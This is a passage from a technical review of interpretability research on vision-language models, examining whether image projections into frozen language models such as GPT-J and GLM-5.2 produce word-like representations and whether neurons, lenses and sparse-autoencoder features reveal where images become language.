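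Text-only prompts, like the one about the cowboy's horse suggested for the ablation test, would test whether the edit also affects ordinary writing. For example, the edited model might complete "The kitten grew up to be a big" with "monkey". If it still wrote "cat", other neurons might be producing the word in that sentence, so one would also have to check whether the edited neurons fired.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* reports neurons that fire on both images and text, which is a reason to expect that rewriting one would have some effect on the model's text. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes a similar test in multilingual models, where ablating a unit shared between languages removed a grammatical concept from many of them, while ablating a language-specific unit had little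 effect.

### Disturbing neurons at the image positions

A more sensible way to change what a model takes from a picture is to intervene where the picture enters. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) did this with a version of MiniGPT-4 that connects an image encoder to Llama-2-7B through a projection. Llama's weights stayed frozen while the projection was trained, so this system is closer to the GPT-J one than LLaVA or InstructBLIP is.

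The first filter compares each picture with a copy in which a program has replaced an object, such as a bear, with plausible background. A neuron passes if its activation at some image position is higher with the bear than without it by more than a threshold. This removes neurons that fire equally on everything, which the GPT-J score lets through because its baseline is zero. The second filter multiplies a neuron's activation by the derivative of the word's logit with respect to that activation, and keeps the neuron if the product exceeds another threshold. Using this derivative also avoids the error that the activation function causes in the GPT-J score.

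Sato and Takagi used 90 COCO pictures, three for each of 30 objects. They accepted a picture only if the original caption named the object and the caption for the painted-over version did not. They set the thresholds by hand, and the listed values for the first filter range from 0.8 to 2.5.

The words these neurons promote are perhaps the best sign that the GPT-J finding carries over to a newer frozen model. For a bicycle picture, Sato and Takagi decoded the five neurons whose activation changed most when the bicycle was removed. Three promote fragments such as "bi", "cy" and "cycle", and another promotes "ride", "rode" and "horse". For a pizza picture, one of the five promotes "bread" and "Baker". Ranking neurons by change in activation doesn't use their output vectors, so this method favours such matches less than the semantic test by Pan and colleagues does. However, the second filter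 does favour neurons that promote the target word. Other neurons on these lists have no obvious connection to the object.

Sato and Takagi tested the neurons' effect by adding random noise to the neurons' activations at all image positions and generating new captions. They did the same with equal numbers of neurons chosen by the GPT-J score and by Pan and colleagues' score, averaging both scores over the image positions. The results below are averages over all objects and three noise levels.

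| How the neurons were chosen | Captions that no longer name the target object (%) | Captions of other pictures that still name their object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J gradient score | 74.6 | 37.4 |
| Pan and colleagues' score | 37.2 | 73.5 |
| Two-stage filtering | 77.1 | 69.6 |

Disturbing the two-stage neurons has a strong effect on the target and does less damage elsewhere. When Sato and Takagi disturbed the banana neurons, MiniGPT-4 still described the room, the window and the ocean view but no longer mentioned the banana. When they disturbed the bear neurons, the model described a large, dark-haired man on the same rocks instead of a bear. Disturbing the neurons chosen by the GPT-J score turned the bear caption into a long row of the letter R, which counts as a success in the first column because it doesn't contain "bear".

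The comparison with Pan and colleagues' score is unfair because Sato and Takagi applied the score at image positions, which it was not designed for. It selected mostly final-layer neurons, whose output at those positions cannot affect the caption. Adding noise to these final-layer neurons could not have removed the object from the caption, however important they are at the last position.

The noise is also far outside the normal range. Its standard deviations were 40, 80 and 120, while the activation differences that qualified a neuron were around 1 or 2. The effect depends heavily on the noise level. For bears, disturbing the two-stage neurons removed the word "bear" from 11 percent of captions at the lowest level and 79 percent at the highest. Disturbing neurons this strongly shows that the model's output is sensitive to them, but not that their ordinary activity conveys the bear.

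The noise also affects more than the target object. All the original captions named their objects, so the 69.6 percent in the last row means that about 30 percent of the captions for other pictures lost theirs. Sato and Takagi also compared the disturbed captions with those for the painted-over pictures, which should be very similar if the neurons carried only the object. On BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, the two-stage neurons scored 0.4607. The neurons selected with Pan and colleagues' score reached 0.4615, even though disturbing them often left the object in the caption.

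### Edits made through pictures and tested on text

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, tested edited models without pictures, but they edited facts about particular people and things, not the names of visible objects. They wrote each question in three forms. The first named the subject in text alone, the second showed a picture and asked about "the person in the image", and the third gave both the picture and the name. For each form, they ranked neurons with the score that Pan and colleagues introduced.

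In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for the text and picture forms had an overlap of 0.018, and the top 1,000 had an overlap of 0.022. Adding the name to the picture made little difference, since that form overlapped with the picture-only form by about 0.93 and hardly at all with the text form. In Qwen-VL, another vision-language model, the overlap between text and picture was around 0.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that these models keep knowledge in separate pathways for images and text.

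The InstructBLIP figure is striking because Vicuna was frozen, but the overlap between the three lists could have a less interesting explanation. Image vectors may strongly activate the same neurons whatever the picture shows, and those neurons could top the list for every question with an image. Comparing the lists for two unrelated people would show whether the neurons have anything to do with the subject.

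The editing results also fit poorly with separate pathways. Fu and colleagues learned changes to the neurons' output vectors in two stages, using questions with pictures for the picture neurons and text for the text neurons. After each stage, they measured how often the model gave exactly the new answer. The table also includes FiNE, an earlier neuron-editing method.

| Model | Edit | New answer, text only (%) | New answer, picture and text (%) |
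|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Picture neurons only | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Text neurons only | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Picture neurons, then text neurons | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| LLaVA | Picture neurons only | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| LLaVA | Text neurons only | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA | Text neurons, then picture neurons | 94.5 | 91.1 |

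In the frozen model, editing only the picture neurons, using only questions with pictures, changed the text-only answer in 86.7 percent of cases, slightly more often than it changed the answer with a picture. The picture neurons must therefore affect text-only answers too, so the low overlap between the top-50 lists for pictures and text evidently doesn't mean that the neurons work for only one kind of input. Transfer to text-only answers was weaker in LLaVA, whose language model had been trained on images.

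Some of this transfer may come from edits that are too broad. Fu and colleagues measured how similar the models' outputs on unrelated questions were before and after editing, with 100 meaning no change. After the picture-only edit, InstructBLIP scored about 46 on both kinds of question. A model altered that much might give the new answer to many questions, including ones about other people. The same concern applies to the cat edit, which would need testing on text where "cat" is the right word and on text where neither "cat" nor "monkey" belongs.

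## Where does the image become language, in the projection or inside the model?

Editing a neuron shows how its output can affect a caption, but the edit comes after the projection, so it doesn't show what the projection gave the model. The projection might output a vector that the language model already uses for the concept of a horse, or one that encodes shapes and textures that later layers turn into that concept. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for words in GPT-J's image prompts, found none, and concluded that the translation happens inside the model. Later studies of other frozen models reach conflicting conclusions, largely because they compare the image vectors with different things.

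### The nearest words to GPT-J's image prompts

For 1,000 random COCO pictures, Schwettmann and colleagues found the five tokens whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to each projected vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They did the same for 1,000 random vectors, then scored the tokens against the pictures. The image prompts and the random vectors scored almost the same, averaging 19.17 and 19.22 on CLIPScore and .3291 and .3286 on BERTScore.

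The researchers also compared the full CLIPScore distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, since two sets of scores can have the same average but different spreads. The test's statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value. Here D was .037, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p > .5). For nouns from human captions, D was above .9.

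For a picture of a snowboarder on a slope, the paper's supplement lists "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged" as the five tokens nearest to one patch. GPT-J captioned the picture "A person jumping on the ice", so the image prompt did convey a person and something like snow.

Every vector has five nearest tokens, even if none of them is close. Two random directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016 (1/√4,096), but the nearest of some 50,000 tokens to a random vector should have a similarity of about 0.07. A weak but real resemblance to "snow" could easily be lost among accidental matches of that size.

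The snowboarder's list suggests another way to miss content. The token "+++" is among the five nearest for six of the 35 patches listed, and "GY" for four, while no token appears for two different random vectors. The image vectors seem to share a component that has nothing to do with what each patch shows. If x is the vector for a patch, m the shared component and d the part specific to that patch, then for any word embedding e

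x · e = m · e + d · e

When m is large, m · e mostly determines which words are nearest, and d has little effect. Schwettmann and colleagues do not report subtracting the average image vector, which would have removed m.

The test rules out the simplest kind of translation, in which the projection turns an image patch of a horse into something close to the embedding of "horse". But a vector can carry meaning for the model without resembling a word embedding, which is only the form a word has before any layer processes it.

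### Looking for output words in later layers

The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream at a given layer, instead of one neuron's output vector. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied it to the picture positions of LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They used 170 COCO pictures with fairly large objects. At the best layer for each picture, the top token named the object at 23.7 percent of the object's patches. That layer was on average 25.7 out of 33. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the rate was 6.5 percent, and the best layer was again late.

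Some of the tokens are more specific than the object's name. Patches on a patterned sweater gave "diam", probably for "diamond", and "cross". *Encoded but Unused* (2026) describes the same progression in LLaVA for a plate. At the plate's patches, the lens returns nothing useful at first, and its name, colour and shape appear only around the middle of the model.

Text might show much the same pattern, so an early failure of the logit lens is poor evidence that the image is still being translated. The lens compares vectors with output words, and in a model with separate input and output matrices, even the embedding of the written word "plate" may not decode to "plate". The lens also tends to show words that might come next. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a picture of printed text. At the patch showing "couch", the logit lens returned "es" and "potato",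 which would continue it as "couches" or "couch potato". LLaVA's language model had also been trained on pictures, so its layers may have learned to move image vectors towards words.

Neo and colleagues also tested whether the projected vectors carry the object's identity. They replaced the vectors at and immediately around a small object, about 33 of 576, with an average vector from 50,000 other pictures. LLaVA then left out the object in 72 percent of the descriptions that had named it, compared with 2 percent when they replaced 40 random vectors. The information is evidently local, but this doesn't show where the image becomes language, because blanking out the object's pixels also makes the model miss it, even though pixels are not language.

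Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's patches and their neighbours to the last position, so the model could not use them directly for its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 left accuracy unchanged, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82 percent of its original level. The object's vectors therefore pass through at least ten layers before the answer depends on reading them. Those layers could do much of the translation into language, but the experiment does not show that they do.

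### Comparing image vectors with words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that the natural comparison for a vector inside a language model is another vector from inside the same model. Their method, LatentLens, first runs about 3 million short descriptions of picture regions through the language model. It stores the residual stream at each word in eight layers, with up to 20 contexts per token. To interpret an image vector, it finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words and sentences. For example, the vector for a patch of a church tower is close to the stored vector for "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". That stored vector differs from the word's embedding because attention has already mixed in information from "large tower".

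Krojer and colleagues trained projections for nine combinations of frozen models, pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP had learned from captioned images, while DINOv2, like BEiT, had learned from images alone. Each projection was a small three-layer network trained on detailed captions averaging 167 words. They also included six existing vision-language models, for a total of 15.

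GPT-5 judged whether each vector was readable. It received the picture with the patch marked, plus the five words, and a vector counted as readable if at least one word was related to the picture. The researchers judged 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 in 84.4 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.68. The two figures imply that chance agreement would be about 51 percent, so GPT-5 is much better than guessing but far from exact.

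| Lens | What it compares the image vector with | Readable, average over 15 models and all layers (%) | The nine frozen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | input embeddings of single tokens | 32 | OLMo 34–62%, Llama 3 20–50%, Qwen2 under 20% |
| Logit lens | output vectors of single tokens | 24 | under 25% in early layers, rising later in most |
| LatentLens | words in context, from several layers | 68 | mostly 60–85% at every layer |

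The embedding lens is similar to the test used on GPT-J, and with OLMo it produced readable words for at least a third of the vectors from the input onward. So whether a projection's output lies near word embeddings depends on the language model, and GPT-J's result doesn't generalize to all projections.

The LatentLens result at the input matters most here because no layer of the language model has processed the vectors at that point, so whatever makes them readable must come from the encoder and the projection. Krojer and colleagues tracked one projection, from CLIP to OLMo, during training. After 100 steps, about 12 percent of the vectors were readable. After 1,000 steps, 67 percent were readable at the input and in the first layer, but only 17 percent in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, about 75 percent were readable throughout. The encoder and language model did not change, so the increase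 came from training the projection alone.

### How much the 68 percent means

The lenient instructions let GPT-5 count a word as a match even if it named something elsewhere in the picture or had only an abstract connection to the picture. Across ten of the models, 65 percent of the matching words named something visible in the patch, 19 percent had an abstract connection, and 16 percent described another part of the picture.

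In a control experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained a projection between CLIP and OLMo only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. Readability fell from 72 percent to 38 percent, and the words that still counted were a few general ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A vector can therefore count as readable without conveying what the patch shows. However, readability was 12 percent after 100 training steps, which suggests that the score is not always so easy to raise. Judging each patch's words against a different picture, as Schwettmann and colleagues did for neurons, would measure the chance level directly.

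The comparison with the other lenses also favours LatentLens because its words all come from descriptions of pictures and it completes word fragments, while the embedding and logit lenses can return any token in the vocabulary. Restricting those two lenses to the same words would show how much of the gap between 68 and 32 percent comes from the difference in vocabulary.

The DINOv2 results are the most relevant to GPT-J. DINOv2's vectors were about as readable as those of the encoders trained with text, so a projection can produce vectors that resemble text even when the encoder was trained without it. But the captions were much worse, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP, so readable vectors evidently do not guarantee that the right details reach the caption. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the readable content affects the model's output.

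They also replaced the three-layer projection between CLIP and OLMo with a single matrix, like the one used with GPT-J, and readability changed by only 0.2 points. On average, 2.1 of the five nearest words matched those from the original projection. Repeating the original training with a different random seed gave 2.5 matches, so switching to a single matrix changed the words only slightly more than a rerun did. They did not try a single matrix with DINOv2, which would have been the closest match to BEiT and GPT-J.

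### Image vectors that resemble the middle of a sentence's processing

LatentLens can match an image vector with text from any stored layer, but the matches skip the early layers. With SigLIP and OLMo, most of the nearest text vectors for the projection's raw output came from layer 8. With SigLIP and Qwen2, they always came from layer 16, whichever layer the image vector was in. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in the six existing models.

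A projection's output can look like noise next to word embeddings, perhaps because it resembles the vectors that the language model produces partway through a sentence, once attention has combined words such as "large", "tower" and "clocks". An image encoder also mixes information between patches, so its vector for a patch resembles a word in context more than a word alone.

As further evidence, Krojer and colleagues cite how little the image vectors change. Their cosine similarity to the starting vector often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. But the image vectors are also longer than the text vectors, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and length alone could keep their direction stable. For example, if the layers add a vector of length 30 at right angles to the starting vector, a starting vector of length 100 keeps a cosine similarity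 of 0.96, while one of length 1 drops to 0.03.

If length is the reason, LatentLens could miss translation inside the model. A neuron that adds "horse" to a very long image vector would barely change the vector's nearest neighbours, even if later layers relied on that addition. High readability at every layer would also be largely one finding, because LatentLens is applied to almost the same vector each time.

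In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues corrected the results for three of the existing models, in which readability had dropped sharply at some layers. A few text vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most image vectors whatever the picture showed. They call these hub neighbours. The correction standardises every dimension,

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

using separate means and standard deviations for image and text vectors. This removes any component shared by all the image vectors, and readability then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent across the layers.

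The recurring "+++" in GPT-J's lists may be a milder case of the same problem, and the correction would be easy to apply there. Hubs might also affect the Mid-Layer Leap. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, every match comes from layer 16. A shared component is a plausible cause, though Krojer and colleagues looked for a few dominant dimensions and found no systematic evidence of them. The correction covers readability in the three existing models, not the layer matches in the frozen ones.

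### Why another method finds a late match

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, using a set-up very close to GPT-J's. They froze CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, and trained only a linear projection. They then used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the language model's activity when processing text. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, many of which have a written description such as "dogs".

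Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the image vectors, how many features it needed, and how often the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture. All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that image vectors fit the model's language features only in the middle to late layers.

The choice of layers may explain much of the disagreement with LatentLens. Venhoff and colleagues compared image vectors at each layer with text features from the same layer. If the projection's output already resembles text from the middle of the model, it will match the text features poorly at layer 2 and well at layer 18, even if the layers in between don't translate it into language. Applying the layer 18 features directly to the projection's output would test this explanation. The error measure also depends on vector length, because the same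 proportional error produces a squared error 100 times larger when the vector is 10 times as long.

The late match does not appear in every model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it in Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the image vectors never came to fit the text features. They then trained projections with a second term in the loss:

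loss = caption error + ‖SAE(h) − h‖²

SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image vector h. The second term, averaged over several layers, penalises the projection for producing vectors that text features cannot rebuild. With this penalty, the image vectors fitted the text features immediately in all the models tested, and the strongest features matched the picture more than three times as often.

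The penalty did little harm to benchmark scores, which fell slightly on most benchmarks for the smallest Gemma model and rose on most of them for Llama. The language model's weights were the same with and without the penalty, so where the image starts to look like text depends on which of the many workable projections training finds, as well as on the language model. Training on captions alone rewards any vector that leads to the right words, whether or not it resembles text.

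### The Jacobian lens on GLM-5.2

Lee and colleagues repeated the nearest-word test on GLM-5.2. Image vectors had an average cosine similarity of .059 to their nearest word, compared with .057 for random vectors of the same length. By this test, GLM-5.2's image prompts contain no more words than GPT-J's.

They then used a Jacobian lens, which asks what the rest of the model would do with a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method for text. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here of every number in the final residual stream with respect to every number in the stream at layer ℓ. The lens averages these tables over many inputs into one matrix J_ℓ, and then scores each word w as

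score(w) = e_w · (J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where e_w is the word's row of the unembedding. The single matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. The original method averages over 1,000 text prompts, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Lee and colleagues averaged over 23 pictures that had passed through the projection.

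On pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" almost everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to rank higher at the dog's patches only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" ranked higher much earlier. The paper's main text gives layer 12 of 78 for this change, but a figure caption gives the first layers.

Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test on six pictures of dogs and six of cats. They counted how often "dog" ranked above "cat" at the dogs' patches and subtracted how often it did so at the cats' patches, which removes any general bias toward one word. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even at the cats' patches.

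Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the encoder and projection, and that the language model only translates them into its own vocabulary. The Jacobian lens alone cannot establish this, because J_ℓ includes the effects of every later layer. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the projection writes (1, 0) for a dog. The unembedding row for "dog" is (0, 1), and a later layer adds 0.8 times the first number to the second. The final vector is (1, 0.8), so "dog" gets a logit of 0.8.

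The logit lens gives "dog" a score of 0 at the input. The derivative of the logit with respect to the input is (0.8, 1), so the Jacobian lens gives it 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8. But the later layer connected the first number with "dog", so the score would be the same whether that number stood for the concept of a dog or for fur and floppy ears.

With a linear projection like GPT-J's, the method could not even separate the projection's output from its input. Write P for the projection, x for the encoder's vector and v for the lens direction of a word. Then

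v · (P x) = (Pᵀ v) · x

so the same score is available from the encoder's vector before the projection has touched it. GLM-5.2's projection is a small nonlinear network, so the equality is not exact there.

The lens uses the same matrix J_ℓ for every picture, so its result still shows that a single fixed direction is enough to separate dogs from cats at the input. If the layers had to assemble "dog" from parts through many steps that varied between pictures, one averaged matrix would probably not work. But the test is a choice between two words, which is much easier than ranking "dog" first in the whole vocabulary.

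### What the probe measures

Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to separate object patches from background patches. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96 on the projection's output, meaning that it scored a random object patch above a random background patch 96 percent of the time. Using all 78 layers of the language model raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

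They take this as further evidence that the concepts arrive from the vision side. However, a probe can separate objects from background without identifying the objects. Sharp focus or a position near the centre would help it as much as a concept of "dog" would. The small gain from the later layers is also weak evidence, because the score could have risen by only 0.04. A fairer test would train a separate probe at each layer to classify the object among dozens of categories.

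### Turning the dog into a cat

In the steering experiment, Lee and colleagues added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the residual stream at a dog's patches. The added vector was 20 percent as long as the average vector there. They tested 12 pictures at two layers each, for 24 cases. In 22 to 24 of these, the logit for "cat" rose above the logit for "dog", and the generated answers changed to "cat". In 11 of 12 cases the model still gave the dog's colour correctly, so the added vector did not simply destroy the image.

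| What they added, at the same relative size | Cases that switched to "cat" |
|---|---|
| Jacobian direction for "cat", at the dog's patches | 22–24 of 24 |
| Random direction | at most 1 of 24 |
| Unembedding row for "cat" | at most 1 of 24 |
| Average difference between cat and dog pictures | at most 1 of 24 |
| Jacobian direction for "cat", at the words of the question | none |

The controls are good evidence that both the direction and the place matter. But the Jacobian direction is by definition the one that raises the logit of "cat" fastest, on average, for a small change in the stream, and none of the other directions was chosen for that. Like the edit that replaced "cat" with "monkey", this success shows that the model's output responds to the direction, but not that the projection normally encodes cats along it.

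The failure of the average difference between image vectors for real cats and real dogs is some evidence against the idea that the projection marks a cat by moving its vector along the Jacobian direction. If it did, the average difference should have pointed largely the same way and had a similar effect. However, Lee and colleagues scaled every direction to the same length, so the average difference might still have worked at a larger size.

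The same experiment failed on the frozen Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. At most 1 of 12 cases switched, whatever the size of the added vector, and computing a separate direction for each picture did not help. The Jacobian lens also separated dogs from cats only weakly in these models. The models still named the animals in the unaltered pictures correctly.

This makes the GLM-5.2 result more meaningful, because it shows that steering with Jacobian directions can fail. It also limits the conclusion, because a frozen model can evidently name an animal without an early signal that this method can read or change. The concept may arrive in a form that a single averaged matrix cannot capture, or the layers of Qwen3 may do more of the conversion from image to language. Lee and colleagues do not attribute the difference to size, since the models also differ in family and reinforcement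 training.

### Two meanings of translation

There is good evidence that image prompts for GPT-J and GLM-5.2 are not made of words, but an image prompt could still have meaning for the model before the layers process it. Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether image prompts are made of words, but their conclusion is closer to the claim that the prompts have no meaning before that processing.

If translation means producing a vector that the unembedding can turn into the right word, it happens mostly inside the model. The same is true of text, whose vectors also have to change between the input embedding and the output. Lee and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector in GLM-5.2 starts at 0.02 and reaches 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by the last layer. This fits a gradual move towards a shared output format, though the rise may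 partly reflect components that the layers add at every position.

If translation means producing a vector like the one the model forms from text about the same thing, the projection seems able to do much of it. LatentLens is the best evidence, because it compares the projection's output, before any layer has changed it, with reference vectors that come entirely from text. The 68 percent figure is uncertain because the judge was lenient, but it would have to be very wrong for the output to carry as little meaning as the nearest-word test suggested.

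None of these later studies examined GPT-J with BEiT. BEiT's features separate species less clearly than CLIP's, so its projection may produce less complete concepts, with GPT-J's neurons adding more. Running LatentLens on GPT-J, with the shared component removed, would show whether the horse patches already resemble text about horses when they enter the first layer. Patches of pandas and hamsters, which GPT-J never named, would more likely resemble text about animals in general.

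## Were the neurons already there before the projection was trained?

Neuron 2019 in GPT-J fires on pictures of horses and promotes "horses". Whether it was already a horse neuron when GPT-J handled only text depends on what "already" means. Some versions of the claim are true because GPT-J was frozen while the projection was trained. The projection's output may resemble what a language model produces from text about the same thing, but this doesn't show what any single neuron did before the projection existed.

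### Four meanings of "already there"

| Possible meaning for neuron 2019 | True before the projection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights existed | Yes | GPT-J was frozen |
| It promoted words such as "horses" | Yes | Its output vector and the unembedding both come from text training |
| It fired on text about horses | Unknown | Only a recording on text could show this |
| Pictures of horses activated it | No | Training the projection created this link |

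For a neuron in the first layer, the rearrangement used for the Jacobian lens shows that this link is the vector Pᵀk, where P is the projection and k is the neuron's input vector. Its 1,024 numbers specify which BEiT features activate the neuron. Text training fixed k, but P starts with arbitrary values, so the neuron initially responds to an arbitrary mixture of BEiT features. Training the projection changes this mixture into one that helps with captions. Neuron 2019 is in layer 14, so earlier layers alter the projected vector before it reaches the neuron, but those layers are frozen too.

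Only the claim about firing on text is open, and it can mean two things. A neuron that promotes "horse" might fire on the word itself and add related words to the residual stream, or it might fire just before the word is expected, as in "the cowboy saddled his". An image patch showing a horse is probably more like the word itself, because the next position usually holds another patch rather than a caption word.

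### Two accounts of how a picture reaches the neuron

GPT-J's text training may have produced neurons that fire on text about horses and promote related words. The projection could then have learned to turn image patches of horses into vectors that activate these neurons. We call this possibility the reuse account.

The alternative, the trigger account, is that training finds any input direction that makes GPT-J write "horse". The neurons activated by that direction need useful outputs, but on text they might fire on something else. For example, a neuron that promotes "horses", "racing" and "ridden" might fire in text on lists of betting odds. If the projection sent patches showing a horse in a field in the direction that activates this neuron, the caption would still mention a horse, even though the image has nothing to do with betting odds.

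A linear projection can send each of the independent directions in BEiT's vectors, of which there are at most 1,024, to any vector in GPT-J's input space. If one direction separates horses from everything else, the projection can send it towards the vectors GPT-J forms from text about horses or towards those it forms from text about betting odds. The training error depends only on the probability of the caption, so it doesn't directly favour either.

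The best argument for reuse is that one matrix has to work for about 3 million captioned pictures. Text training has already connected GPT-J's horse neurons to later parts of the model that make "rider" or "saddle" likely in the right places. A projection that activated these neurons would use all of those connections, while an arbitrary trigger might produce "horse" and little else. The argument for arbitrary triggers is that far more input directions are unlike text than like it, and training only has to find one that works. The image prompts for GPT-J and GLM-5.2 show that an input can work without resembling a word, since they are no closer to words than random vectors are.

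### Why the experiments on GPT-J fit both accounts

In the paper and its supplement, Schwettmann and colleagues start every experiment from pictures and never record a neuron's activations while GPT-J reads a passage without an image. They acknowledge that they did not investigate how the concepts in individual neurons arise from earlier representations.

Decoding uses only a neuron's output vector, so the invented betting-odds neuron would give the same list of horse words as a true horse neuron. Ablation removes the neuron's output, so removing either one would harm the caption equally. The ImageNet test shows that the neurons respond differently to different kinds of picture, but they would also do this if the projection sent each kind towards its own arbitrary trigger.

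Selectivity for pictures may not require a trained language model. If BEiT places horses in one region of its vector space and buses in another, many random directions will separate them to some extent. With 458,752 neurons to choose from, a search would find some that separate them well. The random-encoder controls don't distinguish between the two accounts, because they show that the encoder must organise pictures by content, which both accounts assume.

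A neuron's output words are also a poor guide to what activates it. In the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, a neuron's output words almost never matched what activated it in the lower layers of a text model. The test was strict, but its result is a reason not to assume that a neuron that promotes "horses" also fires on text about horses.

### Text features on pictures

Venhoff and colleagues' experiment on a frozen Gemma model is close to the missing test, although it used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Each feature's description comes from the text that activates it, so if a feature described as "dogs" fires on a picture of a dog, the same feature responds to both text and images of dogs, as the reuse account requires.

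To exclude features that fire too broadly, they removed those active on more than 5 percent of the pictures or more than 0.5 percent of the original text data. For each of 1,000 pictures, they took the three strongest remaining features at any patch and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they also ran a text-only version of each example that stated the answer in words. The match rate settled only around layer 18, which is too late to decide between the accounts. Suppose the betting-odds neuron is in layer 5 and fires on a horse patch. It adds its output vector, which promotes horse words, to the residual stream. A horse feature in layer 18 may respond to that vector just as it would in text. A match in the first few layers, before many neurons have added to the residual stream, would be better evidence for reuse, but the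 match rate there was low.

A linear projection into a frozen model doesn't have to use the parts of the model's representational space that carry meaning in text. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it "must map visual features directly into the LLM's existing representational space", which is true if that space means every vector the model can process. In the Llama system from Kravets and colleagues, the image vectors never came to fit the text features. With DINOv2 as its encoder, the system still answered 76.6 percent of the questions correctly in POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. A projection can evidently be useful without activating matching text features, at least as far as these autoencoders can detect.

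### The same text direction with two projections

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether a direction that represents an object in text has the same meaning at image patches. For each of 100 COCO pictures, they edited the vectors at one object's patches in the first three layers of Gemma-2-2b. To remove the object, they subtracted the direction of its text feature, and to replace it, they added the direction for a different object. They counted a removal as failed if the description still named the object, and a replacement as failed if the description omitted the new object or still named the old one.

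They ran this with projections from ordinary training and with projections trained under the penalty for vectors that text features cannot rebuild.

| Encoder | Training of the projection | Failed removals, out of 100 | Failed replacements, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ordinary | 88 | 97 |
| DINOv2 | with penalty | 4 | 13 |
| I-JEPA | ordinary | 74 | 71 |
| I-JEPA | with penalty | 67 | 36 |
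| CLIP | ordinary | 67 | 78 |
| CLIP | with penalty | 78 | 89 |

The DINOv2 rows are the most informative for GPT-J because DINOv2, like BEiT, learned from pictures alone. Gemma's weights and the text directions were the same in both rows, but replacement failed 97 times with one projection and 13 times with the other. So freezing the model does not guarantee that image vectors will use the directions that carry meaning in text. GPT-J's projection was trained in the ordinary way, without a penalty, and the result for that kind of projection fits the trigger account.

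However, a simpler explanation for the gap may be that the penalty also shortened the image vectors, which Krojer and colleagues found to be very long in other models. Kravets and colleagues used the same steering strength in every condition, so the same addition would have changed shorter vectors proportionally more. Repeating the experiment with additions scaled to the length of the image vectors would test this.

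The penalty did not help with CLIP, and Kravets and colleagues attribute this to where CLIP stores information. When a text feature matched an object in the picture, it fired most strongly on a patch of that object only 20 percent of the time with CLIP and 93 percent of the time with DINOv2. Editing the patches that show a cat will do little if much of the information about the cat is elsewhere.

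*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with random baselines on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The best baseline explained only 7 to 8 percent less of the variation in the vectors, and it did slightly better on a test of causal editing. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a vector consists of meaningful text features. This objection applies less to the comparison of feature descriptions with pictures, because a description has to fit the particular picture.

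### A mismatch in the early layers

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives more evidence that early text features don't fit image vectors well. The study adapted autoencoders trained on a language model to the vision-language model built from it, using 50,000 picture-question pairs. Features in early layers rotated further from their original directions when the adaptation used image positions than when it used only text positions. The study attributes this to a gap between the projection's output and the directions the language model uses.

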